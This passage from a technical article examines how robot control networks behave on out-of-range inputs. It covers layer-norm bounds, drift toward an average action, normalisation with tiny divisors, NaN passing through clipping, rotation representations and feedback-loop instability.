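The theorem also rests on assumptions that a deployed policy doesn't meet. It assumes an infinitely wide network trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error, and it bounds the average over random starting weights, whereas a robot runs one finite network trained from one random start. A policy trained by reinforcement learning also had no fixed set of targets. Architecture is less of a limitation, because the paper extends the result to most common activation functions, and to networks with convolutions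 or attention if they begin with a linear layer and a layer norm.

Experiments on finite networks agree with the theory. The team trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units on three one-dimensional datasets, which were a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola with 100 points each, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Without a layer norm, the network's output continued the trend it had at the edge of the data. With a layer norm, the output soon levelled off, and it made little difference whether the layer norm came before the first hidden layer, the last, or both.

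The team also ran a test on protein data, which is closer to a robot's sensor readings because it has nine numerical inputs. They trained on smaller proteins and tested on larger ones, using R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the mean. On the larger proteins, networks with a layer norm scored 0.50 and the plain network 0.31, although they had scored almost the same on proteins like those in training. The plain network also made more extreme predictions. XGBoost, a method that adds up many decision trees, scored 0.27, even though its output is bounded because each tree can return only a fixed set of values. A bounded output was therefore no advantage by itself here, so the layer norm must also have helped in some other way. The paper acknowledges that stable extrapolation need not be correct and that continuing the linear trend is better on some problems.

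### A bound for one trained network

For a single network with fixed weights, a much simpler argument gives a bound, with no assumption about width or training. Squaring and adding the outputs of a layer norm gives

z̃₁² + … + z̃_m² = ((z₁ − μ)² + … + (z_m − μ)²)/σ² = m

so the vector that leaves the layer norm always has length √m, whatever the input. With 128 units that is 11.3. The later layers compute a continuous function of this vector, and a continuous function on a closed and bounded set has a largest value. If the output layer comes directly after the layer norm, with weights w and bias b, then

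|f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖√m + |b|

Many layer norms also multiply each value by a learned scale and add a learned shift, which changes the bound's value but doesn't remove it. When all the z values are equal, σ is zero, so software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. The normalized vector's length is then at most √m, though the layer norm can be very steep near such inputs.

The argument requires every path from the input to the output to pass through a layer norm. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can break this condition. For example, the output of a network of the form x + g(LN(x)), where LN is the layer norm, grows with x even if g(LN(x)) stays bounded. Adding a layer norm just before the output layer restores the bound.

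An engineer can calculate this bound from the trained weights. If it is too large, the network needs changes or the action needs a separate limit. For a joint-position action with ‖w‖ = 0.5 and no bias, the bound for 128 units allows a target of up to 5.7 radians, which is most of a full turn. This simple argument holds for any weights, however large. The theorem gives a limit that depends only on the data and the architecture, at least for the average of very wide networks, so it provides a reason to expect reasonable behaviour before anyone has seen the weights.

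Another result in the same paper, Proposition 3.4, seems at first to contradict both. It states that networks with layer norms can fit the training data as well as possible and still have outputs with no upper limit. The construction behind it is easiest to follow with a single number z. Let the layer before the layer norm produce the four values K, z, −z and −K, where K is a large constant. Their mean is zero and their standard deviation is √((K² + z²)/2). If the next layer multiplies the normalised z by K/√2, the result is

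g(z) = Kz/√(K² + z²)

With K = 1,000, g(1) = 0.9999995 and g(10) = 9.9995. The large constants dominate the standard deviation, so the layer norm divides by almost the same number every time, and the next layer reverses this by multiplying. Putting g in front of the tilt example changes its outputs on the training data by about a millionth at most. At x = 10 the network still outputs 21.4, even though every path now passes through a layer norm.

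The output stays below 2,500 because g never reaches 1,000. Setting K to a million raises this bound to about 2.5 million. Each network in this family has a finite bound, but no single bound covers the whole family. The supremum in Proposition 3.4 is infinite because it is taken over all parameters that minimise the training error as well as all inputs, whereas the simple argument fixes the weights first. Theorem 3.3 covers only the solutions that gradient descent reaches from ordinary random starting weights, averaged over those starts.

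A layer norm therefore doesn't guarantee that a network's outputs are small. For the outputs to be large, training would have to produce something like these huge constants, and in the toy experiments it did not. Calculating the bound from the weights is still worthwhile, since it takes seconds and doesn't assume that training keeps the constants small.

### Drift toward the average output

Experiments on images and text point to a different kind of behaviour. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions on unfamiliar inputs often move toward one constant value. They call it the optimal constant solution, the single output that would give the lowest average loss on the training data if the network had to ignore its input:

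f* = the value of f that minimises L(f, y₁) + … + L(f, y_N)

where L is the loss. For squared error, f* is the average of the training targets. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among categories, it is the share of each category in the training data.

The team trained networks on seven image datasets, including everyday objects, skin lesions and faces, and one dataset of Amazon reviews. They tested each network on inputs that differed from its training data, for example through added noise or blur, sketches in place of photographs, or patients from other countries. They used three losses: cross-entropy, squared error and a Gaussian loss, for which the network predicts both a mean and a spread. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. A score of 0.5 means the classifier could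 only guess, and a score of 1 means it could always tell.

As this score rose, the predictions moved closer to the constant for all three losses. The Gaussian loss results help rule out a simpler explanation, that all outputs shrink toward zero, because the predicted spread grew on unfamiliar inputs, toward the large spread that suits a guess made without seeing the input.

The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker. The team kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified, to make them differ more from the training data. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may itself have moved the predictions toward the constant.

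Kang and colleagues also examined the layers to explain the drift. After training, a layer's weight matrix responds strongly to a few directions. The features of training inputs, which are the values one layer passes to the next, lie mostly along those directions. The features of unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them, so multiplying by the matrix makes these features smaller. They shrink further at each layer until little of the input is left and the biases determine the output. When the team replaced the features at a late layer with zeros, the biases alone gave almost exactly the optimal constant. The shrinkage appeared in small networks for handwritten digits and for objects, and in a larger one trained on ImageNet. It also appeared in digit and object networks with layer norms.

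The paper documents two exceptions. One is adversarial inputs, which are digits altered to mislead the classifier. By the team's measure they were more unfamiliar than ordinary test digits, yet they produced larger features and moved the predictions away from the constant. The other occurred in a network that estimates age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved its predictions toward the constant. Impulse noise, in which scattered pixels jump to extreme values, raised its age estimates and moved them away from the constant. The team wasn't sure why, but suggested that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This exception is more worrying for robots because scattered bad pixels are an ordinary camera fault that can occur without an attacker.

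None of the eight datasets comes from a robot, and the team left imitation learning and reinforcement learning to future work. Their closest task to control let a network classify an image or abstain, with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. One version was trained to predict the points for each choice. With ten categories, the constant solution for any single category is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points, against 0 for abstaining, so abstaining gets the highest predicted score as the outputs drift toward the constant solution. This version abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier, which was never trained with abstaining as a correct answer, almost never abstained. The training objective determines the constant solution, so a designer can try to make it a cautious choice.

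### Joint readings and camera images

An input can leave the training data by moving further out in a familiar direction or by pointing in an unfamiliar one, and each of the two accounts describes one of these cases. Kang and colleagues' theory of why the features shrink illustrates the difference. It uses ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers and considers only inputs of length 1 or less. In such a network, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the signal by 10, so a familiar input that grows in size produces the growth that Xu and colleagues describe.

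A simple model shows how the number of inputs enters. Suppose a network responds to just one direction u in its input space,

f(x) = b + c(u · x)

and training inputs of length R lie along u. A new input of the same length in a random direction has a component of about R/√d along u, where d is the number of inputs. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, d is 10,000 and the signal falls to about 1% of its usual strength, which leaves little more than the bias b. With the 48 numbers that FFTAI's walking policy reads at each step, it falls only to about 14%. Now suppose instead that joint angles arrive in degrees when the network expects radians. The vector of angles keeps its direction and becomes 57 times longer, so the part of the signal that depends on it also grows 57-fold.

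A pixel in an ordinary camera image can't go below black or above white, so after normalisation it usually lies within a few standard deviations of the mean. An unfamiliar image therefore nearly always differs from the training images in its pattern rather than in the size of its pixel values. A joint velocity or a force reading may have no comparable limit once a sensor fails or a conversion goes wrong. The score that Kang and colleagues used stops at 1, so a test set ten times outside the training range and another a thousand times outside it would both get the top score.

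Ziomek and colleagues also regard the two sets of findings as compatible. Their kernel starts from the quantity x · x′/d + s², where s sets the initial size of the biases. When d is very large, two inputs are usually close to perpendicular, and the constant s² dominates unless the inputs are also very large. The kernel is then nearly constant, and so is the prediction. The construction for Theorem 3.1 also requires all the training inputs to lie within 90 degrees of one another, which is unlikely in high dimensions.

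Linear growth in the output is the main concern for a policy that takes a few dozen joint and body measurements through ReLU layers, especially when a single reading goes far out of range. For a policy that takes only camera images, drift toward an average action is the better first guess, except with adversarial patterns and faults like impulse noise. Neither account is sufficient for the many policies that take both kinds of input, because the image features may fade toward a constant while one bad joint reading still dominates the output.

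The average action isn't always safe. If the actions are joint velocities that average near zero, the robot nearly stops. If they are joint positions, it moves to the average posture in the demonstrations, even if something is in the way. A robot that needs continual corrections to stay upright will fall under any constant command.

Recent tests of robot policies mostly measure task success rather than the outputs themselves. *ODE Policy* (2026) compares ways of generating robot actions on LIBERO-plus, a set of simulated manipulation tasks with disturbances that were absent from training. After one pass through the training data, the new method succeeded in 30.1% of trials, against 22.6% for ACT, an established imitation-learning method. With more training, it matched the best alternatives. Its lead was largest under sensor noise, while some of the other methods coped better with a changed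 starting pose. All of them failed when the camera was moved. The success rates don't show whether a failed trial involved an enormous action, a near-constant one or an ordinary one at the wrong moment.

*Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) addresses the unreliability of imitation learning outside the region of its demonstrations. The policy is built so that its trajectories converge whatever the disturbance, and the paper reports large improvements in simulated manipulation and navigation. Convergence concerns where the motion ends up, not the size of any single action.

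An engineer can test this behavior without moving the robot, using only a trained policy and a log of normal sensor readings. The test is to multiply one input at a time by 2, 10 and 100, replace camera frames with noise or with scenes from another room, and record the size of the action before any clipping. Straight-line growth, levelling off and drift toward a constant would be easy to tell apart on a plot.

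## Division by small numbers in normalisers and input features

A physically ordinary reading can produce a network input far outside the training data. The normaliser divides each signal by a number calculated from that data, and other preprocessing steps divide by a length or a time interval. When the divisor is close to zero, a small disturbance becomes a very large input, and the output of a ReLU network can grow in proportion.

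### Signals that hardly moved in training

In practice the normaliser's formula has one extra term:

z = (x − μ)/(σ + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero but doesn't keep the result small. The gain from the reading to the network's input is 1/(σ + ε). If a waist joint reads 0.05 radian away from its training average and σ is 0.001, as in the earlier example, the network receives 50. If the joint never moved in training, σ is zero and the gain depends on ε alone. Hugging Face's *Implement your own Robot Processor*, a guide to the LeRobot library for robot learning, uses a default ε of 10⁻⁸, which turns the same 0.05 radian into an input of 5 million. With 10⁻⁶, another common choice, the network receives 50,000.

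Constant signals are common because developers often train one model on many robots and use the same list layout for all of their data. *Normalization statistics*, a guide to the π₀ robot models, describes a layout with places for a second arm and a moving base, which many robots lack. In *pi05-piper1h-ea*, a set of models trained on recordings of one arm in a two-arm format, all seven numbers for the other arm are exactly zero throughout the data. Only 7 of the models' 32 action dimensions carry any signal.

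Physical Intelligence warns in the troubleshooting notes for *openpi*, its collection of open robot models, that rarely used dimensions can end up with tiny statistics, which lead to "huge states and actions after normalization". It suggests editing the statistics by hand as a workaround. The entry is listed under diverging training loss, so it describes a fault that shows up during training. A dimension that is constant throughout the data is harder to notice, because every training value equals μ, so z is always zero and training runs normally. The large value appears only when the signal changes on the real robot.

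Comments in the source code of OpenTau, another open-source library for training robot policies, describe values on constant or padding dimensions blowing up to about 10⁸. The code now replaces any σ below 10⁻⁸ with 1, so a deviation of 0.05 stays 0.05. It also logs a warning when a supposedly constant signal deviates by more than 0.01, because the usual cause is outdated statistics or an earlier step that overwrote the value with zero.

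The guard only covers values of σ that are almost exactly zero. A σ of 0.001 passes through unchanged, and the waist joint still produces a normalised value of 50. Rounding can leave a constant signal with a computed σ of about 10⁻⁷, which is above the threshold and turns 0.05 into about 450,000. A second check in OpenTau flags any normalised value far from the usual scale, but the warning comes from the training loop, so someone running the finished policy on a robot wouldn't see it.

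A safer rule is to give σ a minimum in physical units. With a minimum of 0.01 radian for a joint position, the gain can't exceed 100, and the waist joint's normalised deviation becomes 5. The drawback is that useful information in movements of a thousandth of a radian would reach the network as a very weak signal.

### What one bad sample does to each scaling method

Standard deviation is one of several ways to set the scale. Min-max scaling maps the smallest training value to −1 and the largest to 1. Quantile scaling does the same with two percentiles, usually the 1st and the 99th. Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FAN*, a study of how scaling affects robots that learn one task after another, write it as

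z = 2(x − q₀₁)/(q₉₉ − q₀₁ + ε) − 1

where q₀₁ and q₉₉ are the two percentiles. The methods differ most when the data contain an outlier. Take 10,000 joint readings spread evenly between −1 and 1 radian, plus a single faulty reading of 100:

| Scaling | Normal readings become | The faulty reading becomes | An error of 0.1 in a network output becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | −0.87 to 0.86 | 87 | 0.12 rad |
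| Min-max | −1 to −0.96 | 1 | 5.1 rad |
| Quantile | −1.02 to 1.02 | 102 | 0.10 rad |
| Quantile, clipped to ±1 | −1 to 1 | 1 | 0.10 rad |

(The last column applies when the same numbers are actions and the controller converts the network's output back to radians.)

One sample in 10,000 has doubled the standard deviation from 0.58. This affects min-max scaling most, because the normal readings now occupy 2% of the available range and the network can barely distinguish them. Quantile scaling is almost unaffected, which is why *VLA Foundry* (2026), a training framework that supports all these methods, recommends percentiles for signals with outliers.

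Min-max scaling becomes more fragile as developers combine datasets. *VLA Foundry* and the *lerobot utils* in OmniGibson, a robot simulator from Stanford, take the lowest minimum and highest maximum across all datasets. A single faulty reading in one dataset then sets the range for all of them.

Quantile scaling has the opposite weakness. Suppose a signal records whether a seldom-used tool is on, and is 0 in 99.5% of the samples and 1 in the rest. The 1st and 99th percentiles are both 0, so the range is zero and a normal reading of 1 becomes 200 million with ε = 10⁻⁸. Min-max scaling would give 1, and mean-and-standard-deviation scaling about 14. The quantile range can exclude rare movements as well as faults, which explains why the troubleshooting notes from Physical Intelligence mention q01 and q99 as well as σ.

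Clipping after normalisation limits the size of every network input. *HeiSD* (2026) uses the 95th percentile as the top of its range and then clips to between 0 and 1, although it clips signals that trigger a switch between decoding methods, not sensor readings. Clipping a robot's normalised inputs to ±5 would reduce the waist joint's value of 50, or 5 million, to 5.

Clipping the normalised input to ±5 would not reduce the gain inside those limits. With σ = 0.001 the gain is still 1,000, so vibration of 0.002 radian moves the input between −2 and 2. All readings beyond 0.005 radian in a given direction produce the same input, so the network cannot use that input to distinguish a joint that has moved slightly from one that has broken. An input of 5 is also still outside the training distribution for a dimension that was always 0 in training.

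The choice of scaling can decide whether a policy usually succeeds or usually fails. *E0* (2025) reports that its model, which chooses actions from a fixed set of discrete values, succeeded in 84.3% of trials on the simulated LIBERO tasks with quantile scaling and in 7.6% with mean and standard deviation scaling. Discrete values need a fixed range, which scaling by mean and standard deviation doesn't provide, so the gap may be much smaller for models with continuous outputs. The success rates don't show how large the failed actions were.

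### From network output back to a motor command

After the network has run, the controller reverses the scaling to get an action in physical units. For the two main methods this is

a = μ + z(σ + ε)

a = q₀₁ + (z + 1)/2 · (q₉₉ − q₀₁ + ε)

Here the danger is a large statistic, because it multiplies the network's output. In the min-max row of the table, which uses the minimum and maximum in place of the percentiles, an ordinary network output of 0 becomes a target of 49.5 radians. A model trained on these statistics would learn to output about −0.98 for a normal action, but it would have to be accurate to 0.002 to place the joint within 0.1 radian.

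Statistics from the wrong robot cause the same kind of error without any bad data. *Normalization statistics* recommends trying the original statistics when fine-tuning a π₀ model on a robot that matches one from its training, but only if both follow the same action definitions. These definitions can differ even when the format looks the same. The seventh number is the gripper on a six-joint arm and the last joint on a seven-joint one. Most of the robots use joint angles, while the DROID setup uses joint velocities. Suppose a DROID policy's correct range is −0.5 to 0.5 rad/s, and an engineer loads a range of −2.5 to 2.5 from an arm that takes angles. A network output of 0.4 should mean 0.2 rad/s, but the robot receives 1 rad/s. Every command on that joint is five times too fast.

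This mistake is easy to make because the statistics are separate from the network. LeRobot used to store the statistics among the model's weights and now keeps them in separate processing components, according to Hugging Face. Its guide shows how to load a pretrained policy with statistics from the user's own dataset because, it says, the original ones are rarely available. A network that has not trained with the new statistics still produces numbers on the old scale. In one forum question, *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user found no statistics in a released model's files and asked whether a fine-tuned version's statistics would do for testing.

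Hong and colleagues tested such a mismatch on real arms. In one of their five procedures, the policy trained on each task with that task's own statistics, but the controller converted all its outputs with the first task's statistics. They count such mismatches among the causes of severe failures. Their own method calculates the percentiles once, from eight practice movements recorded beforehand, and keeps them fixed. They report that it performed best in all four task sequences. They scored task progress, not action size, so the study shows that consistent statistics matter but not how often a mismatch produces a violent movement.

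Replacing a tiny σ by 1 also affects how network outputs are converted back into actions. If an arm never moved in training, the plain formula turns a network output of 0.5 into a shift of 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ radian, so the arm stays still whatever the network outputs. OpenTau applies its replacement in both directions so that normalising a value and reversing the step gives the value back. The same output of 0.5 then becomes a target half a radian from the arm's training position. The network learns to output about zero for this arm, but an unfamiliar input could change that. Ignoring the network's output for action dimensions that were constant in training, and holding them at their training values, would remove the risk.

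The conversion does not limit the result. In the sample control loop in Hugging Face's *Introduction to Processors*, the converted action goes directly to the robot. A comment marks where users can add their own processing, so any limit on the command at that point is up to them.

### Zero-length vectors, undefined angles and dead sensors

Many policies receive a direction, such as the direction from the hand to a target. The usual calculation divides the vector by its length:

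u = v/‖v‖

When the hand reaches the target, the length is zero and 0/0 gives NaN (not a number). Adding ε to the length gives a vector of zeros instead, which may never have occurred as an input in training. Close to the target, the direction is valid but almost meaningless. If the hand is 1 mm to the left of the target, u points right, and if it is 1 mm to the right, u points left. Moving the hand 2 mm therefore changes the input by 2, a gain of 1,000 per metre, even though the length of u never exceeds 1. Giving the network v itself avoids the division.

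An orientation quaternion must have length 1, but a dead sensor may return four zeros. Normalising that reading divides zero by zero and gives NaN. If the code doesn't normalise, the result depends on which version of the rotation formula it uses. FFTAI's version, as noted earlier, reverses gravity. Another common version, whose diagonal terms have the form 1 − 2(y² + z²), gives no rotation, so a robot with a dead orientation sensor appears to be perfectly upright. A third, which uses only squares and products of the four numbers, gives a gravity vector of zero. All three formulas agree on every valid quaternion, so ordinary tests would not reveal the difference.

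Angles have a similar problem. atan2(y, x) returns the direction of the point (x, y), which is undefined at (0, 0). C and Python normally return 0 there without any error, but if x is a negative zero, which rounding can produce, they return π or −π. Close to the origin, tiny errors in x or y can turn the angle to any direction. This happens to the yaw angle near gimbal lock, where both arguments of atan2 approach zero.

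A velocity calculated from successive positions is the change in position divided by the time between readings. If a joint sensor freezes while the joint moves 0.3 radian, the calculated velocity is zero during the fault. When the sensor recovers, the whole change appears in one 20 ms step, and the network receives a velocity of 15 rad/s. If two readings had timestamps only 0.1 ms apart, 0.001 radian of noise would produce a velocity of 10 rad/s.

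While a sensor is stuck, its reading usually lies well within the training range, so neither the normaliser nor clipping corrects it. The policy may keep pushing a joint that appears not to respond.

When a sensor reading is missing, the software has to substitute a value, and it often uses zero. If a joint averaged 1.2 radians in training with a standard deviation of 0.05, normalisation turns that zero into −24. Substituting the training mean gives the network an input of 0, which is not dangerously large but is wrong if the joint is away from its mean position. Repeating the last good reading is reasonable for a few steps, but after that it has the same effect as a stuck sensor.

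### How NaN passes through a limit

A clipping function keeps ordinary numbers between two limits. A typical one works like this:

if x < −1, return −1; if x > 1, return 1; otherwise return x

Every comparison with NaN is false, so NaN fails both tests and the function returns it unchanged. The standard clipping functions in NumPy and PyTorch, two widely used Python libraries, also return NaN. With Python's built-in min and max the result depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the arguments:

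| Expression, with x = NaN | Result |
|---|---|
| min(max(x, −1), 1) | NaN |
| max(−1, min(x, 1)) | −1 |
| max(−1, min(1, x)) | 1 |

For any ordinary number, all three give the same answer. For NaN, the last two give the largest permitted action, in opposite directions. If NaN reaches a motor driver that expects integers, C doesn't define the result of the conversion. A typical x86 processor gives the most negative integer available, and an ARM processor gives zero.

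A single NaN reading is enough to make every action NaN. The first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, and any sum that contains NaN is NaN, even when the weight is zero. PyTorch's ReLU also returns NaN for a NaN input. FFTAI's policy takes five steps of readings as input, so a NaN reading stays in the input for five steps. If the code also feeds NaN actions back into the policy unchanged, every later action is NaN until the policy is reset.

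Very large inputs can also become NaN. Some controllers run their networks in a 16-bit format whose largest finite value is 65,504. The 5 million from the waist joint becomes infinity in this format, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN.

NaN can also get into the weights during training. In *Policy returning NaN weights and NaN biases*, a thread on the forum for the reinforcement-learning software Ray, a user was training a controller for the joints of a simulated robot. The user added checks that stopped the program at the first NaN, and traced it to the calculation of the training gradients, from which it spread to the weights. The simulator had initially looked like the cause because it returned NaN joint positions after repeated large actions. This is one person's debugging, but it shows that checking the sensor readings isn't enough, because even a valid reading produces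 a NaN action once the weights contain NaN.

Testing for infinity doesn't catch NaN. OpenTau fills its statistics with infinity until the user loads real ones, and stops with an error if any infinity remains, which catches missing statistics. But a single missing value in the training data can make σ NaN, which passes this test. It also passes the test for a tiny σ, because NaN < 10⁻⁸ is false. Checking that the number is finite is reliable, but the check has to come before clipping, which may replace NaN with a full-size command.

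### The slope of a layer norm

A layer norm also divides by a standard deviation. Large inputs are harmless here, but the divisor is almost zero when all the values in the layer are nearly equal.

Two units are enough to work this out. Let their values be x and −x. The mean is 0 and the variance is x². With ε added to the variance, as software usually does, the first unit's output is

g(x) = x/√(x² + ε)

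which always lies between −1 and 1. Its derivative is

g′(x) = 1/√(x² + ε) − x²/(x² + ε)^(3/2) = ε/(x² + ε)^(3/2)

The denominator is smallest at x = 0, so the slope is greatest there and equals 1/√ε. With PyTorch's default ε of 10⁻⁵, this maximum slope is 316. A change in x from −0.003 to 0.003 moves the output from −0.69 to 0.69. At x = 0.1, the slope is only 0.01. A layer norm therefore has a bounded output but can have a high gain.

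With more than two units, the steep region is wider. Changing all the deviations from the mean in proportion gives the same slope as before, with the layer's standard deviation σ in place of x. But the values can also change in other patterns, and for a change at right angles to the present deviations the gain is

1/√(σ² + ε)

At σ = 0.1 this is still 10, a thousand times the slope in the two-unit case.

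The effect on the robot depends on the later layers. In the joint-position policy with 128 units and output weights of length 0.5, the target can never exceed 5.7 radians. But if all 128 values are equal and then shift by a vector of length 0.01 in the direction of the output weights, the target moves by 1.5 radians. The target stays within its bound but can change by that much from one step to the next.

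Degenerate inputs are more likely than normal ones to produce nearly equal values. If a network's biases are small, an input of zeros from failed sensors makes every value in the first layer close to zero. A covered camera makes all the pixels almost the same, and a layer norm applied directly to them amplifies the remaining noise. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 is amplified to 0.30, and noise of 0.01 to 0.95, almost the strength of a real image. Raising ε to 0.001 would reduce the maximum gain from 316 to 32 and the normalised level of the fainter noise from 0.30 to 0.03. It would also weaken real images with low contrast. Changing ε after training slightly changes all the network's outputs, so it is best chosen beforehand.

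## Steep responses and feedback

A policy can be steep even when it has no layer norm and all its actions are normal in size. Often the task causes this, because the correct action jumps from one value to another when the input changes slightly. Each action also changes the next input, so the robot's movement can absorb or amplify a sudden change.

### Correct answers that jump

Suppose a robot's hand moves forward past a post. In the demonstrations, the hand moves left at 0.4 m/s when the post is slightly right of its path, and right at 0.4 m/s when the post is slightly left of it. If the post is 0.01 metre off the path in the closest demonstrations on either side, a network that fits both must change its output by 0.8 m/s over 0.02 metre, so its gain reaches at least 40 somewhere in between. If the post were only 0.001 metre off the path in those demonstrations, the minimum gain would rise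 to 400.

A continuous function can't get from −0.4 to 0.4 without passing through zero, so for some position of the post the network moves the hand neither left nor right, and the hand hits the post. More demonstrations near the centre shrink the range of positions where this happens, but they also make the network's response steeper.

If the demonstrators sometimes go left and sometimes right from the same position, training on squared error produces the average of the two, which again leads into the post. Inverse kinematics has a similar problem when an arm can reach the same pose with its elbow up or down.

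Some policies avoid averaging by drawing an action at random from those that fit the demonstrations. Diffusion Policy, which turns random noise into a sequence of actions, works this way. But a policy that chooses again at every step can keep switching between plans. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this in simulation. Until time ran out, one robot jittered between pushing a T-shaped block to the right and moving around it to push it upward. Another, in a kitchen, approached a light switch, abruptly changed course toward a knob and collided.

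Orientation targets can jump purely because of how orientation is represented. If a wheel's angle runs from 0 to 2π, the number drops from almost 2π to 0 as the wheel completes a turn, although the wheel moves smoothly. Using the cosine and sine of the angle removes the jump. Zhou, Yang and colleagues showed in *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) that no representation of 3D rotations with four or fewer numbers can be continuous over all rotations. The space of 3D rotations is topologically equivalent to real projective 3-space, which topologists had already proved can be embedded in five-dimensional Euclidean space but not in four-dimensional space.

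A quaternion and its negative describe the same rotation, so software often keeps the version whose first number is positive. A turn of 179 degrees about the vertical axis is then (0.0087, 0, 0, 1), and a turn of 181 degrees is (0.0087, 0, 0, −1). The orientations differ by only 2 degrees, but the last number jumps from 1 to −1. A network that passes smoothly between these two quaternions outputs (0.0087, 0, 0, 0) halfway. Scaled to length 1, this becomes (1, 0, 0, 0), which means no rotation, although the correct output is a half turn.

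Zhou and colleagues found errors of this size in a simple test. They trained a network with 128 units per hidden layer to convert rotation matrices to another form, then tested it on 100,000 random rotations. When the output was a quaternion, Euler angles or an axis and an angle, most errors were below 25 degrees, but some reached 180 degrees. With forms that use five or six numbers, no error exceeded 2 degrees. The six-number form also did best when networks estimated the rotation of 3D airplane models and the joint rotations of human figures.

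The six numbers are the first two columns of the rotation matrix. The software scales the first column to length 1, removes the part of the second that lies along the first, scales what remains to length 1, and calculates the third column from the other two. Scaling divides by a length, so it fails if the network outputs a zero column or two parallel ones. Near such outputs, the rotation is very sensitive to small changes in the six numbers.

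Using more numbers to describe an orientation doesn't always help. Xiang and Li (2020), in *Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks*, point out that symmetry in the input can bring the problem back. A plain square box looks the same after a quarter turn, so one image can have several correct orientations, however many numbers describe each one. A robot that needs only a limited range of orientations may not have the problem at all. Zhou and colleagues mention an earlier robot-control network that output the sines and cosines of Euler angles and achieved very low errors because its range of angles avoided the jumps.

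### Policies that jump between extremes

Reinforcement learning can produce jumps that no demonstrator ever made. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, studied why trained policies so often choose the largest permitted action in one direction or the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. Their explanation comes from optimal control. Suppose the action a lies between −1 and 1 and the equations of motion are linear in a. The best action at each moment must then maximise

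k·a − c(a)

where k measures how much a push in the positive direction improves future rewards, and c(a) is the cost of the action itself. If actions cost nothing, the best choice is 1 whenever k is positive and −1 whenever k is negative. A tiny change in the robot's state that flips the sign of k moves the action by 2. A cost of |a| adds a range of k in which the best action is zero, but the jumps remain. With a cost of a², the best action is k/2, cut off at −1 and 1, and it changes smoothly with k.

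The team trained policies with four learning algorithms on simulated tasks such as walking, running and balancing a pole. Six of the eight tasks had no penalty for large actions. Ordinary policies could output any value but tended towards the extremes in several tasks. Policies that could output only the two extremes for each motor generally performed about as well. They were also about as robust to sensor noise, delays and dropped readings, possibly because the simulated robots' inertia smoothed out the switching.

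Repeated switching at full strength wears out a physical robot's motors and wastes energy. Adding penalties for large actions and sudden changes made the actions smaller and smoother. But the penalties could also reduce performance in the four-legged running task, and in tasks with rare rewards some policies minimised the penalties and never learned the task. These are 2021 results from standard benchmarks, so they explain where extreme actions come from but do not measure how common such actions are in robots trained today.

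### How a feedback loop amplifies errors

A one-number model shows what happens when each action affects the next input. Let x be the robot's deviation from where it should be, such as its tilt in some convenient unit, and let

x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t)

where u is the policy's action. Without any action, the deviation grows by 20% per step, as the tilt of a falling robot does. Suppose the training data cover deviations between −1 and 1, and on that range the policy has learned u = −0.7x. Each step then halves the deviation, because 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5.

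The data don't determine what the policy does beyond 1. Here are three continuations that fit the training data equally well:

| Policy outside the training range | Start | Next three states | Starts that run away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: u stays at −0.7 or 0.7 | 4 | 4.1, 4.22, 4.36 | beyond 3.5 |
| Steeper: slope of −2.5 | 7 | −7.3, 7.69, −8.20 | beyond 6 |
| Unchanged: u = −0.7x | 7 | 3.5, 1.75, 0.875 | none |

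The flat policy, which a layer norm or a tanh tends to produce, never commands more than 0.7, so it cannot overcome the 20% growth once x exceeds 3.5. The steeper policy responds in the correct direction but overshoots, and beyond x = 6 each overshoot is larger than the last. This oscillation would look much like the thrashing of the suspended H1. The policy with the unchanged slope recovers from any start. From x = 100 it commands −70, which is 100 times the largest action in training but is the correct response if the motor can deliver it.

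In all three cases, the deviation shrinks in a given step only if |1.2x + u| is less than |x|, which means that for positive x, u must lie between −2.2x and −0.2x. The flat policy becomes too weak when x exceeds 3.5, because 0.7 is then less than 0.2x. The steeper policy becomes too strong when x exceeds 6, because 2.5x − 1.8 is then more than 2.2x. The magnitude of a safe policy's output therefore has to grow with x but stay below 2.2x.

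The conclusion about bounded actions changes for a robot that settles by itself. If the factor of 1.2 is replaced with 0.8, the deviation shrinks by 20% per step without any action. Actions of size 0.7 or less then cannot hold the deviation much above 3.5 for long, even if every action has the wrong sign, so the flat policy is safe in that sense. Under the steeper policy, the deviation still grows without limit if it starts beyond about 2.6. Whether a bounded or linearly growing output is safe therefore depends on the slope of the policy and on how the robot moves without it.

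Steepness inside the training range has a milder effect in this model. If the factor is the original 1.2 and the policy commands −0.4 whenever x is positive and 0.4 whenever it is negative, the states after x = 0.01 are −0.388, −0.066, 0.321 and −0.014. The deviation never settles at zero, but it never exceeds 0.4 in magnitude. The robot shakes but doesn't fall, as long as the deviation starts below 2.

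### Good averages and bad trajectories

A policy can have a good average score and still fail badly from particular starting states. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) studied such failures in two simulated tasks, swinging a pendulum up to balance and doing the same with a pole on a moving cart. They compared deep networks, small networks trained to copy them, and short formulas that do the same job. For each policy, they used a search program to look for the starting states that led to the worst total score. Some of these states led to what the paper calls persistent solutions, trajectories that stay away from the desired balance point for the whole test.

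For some of these trajectories, the team proved that the pendulum would cycle forever. A computer carried out the proofs using intervals instead of single numbers, so rounding errors couldn't create a false cycle. The cycles are also stable, so a pendulum that starts close to one stays close to it.

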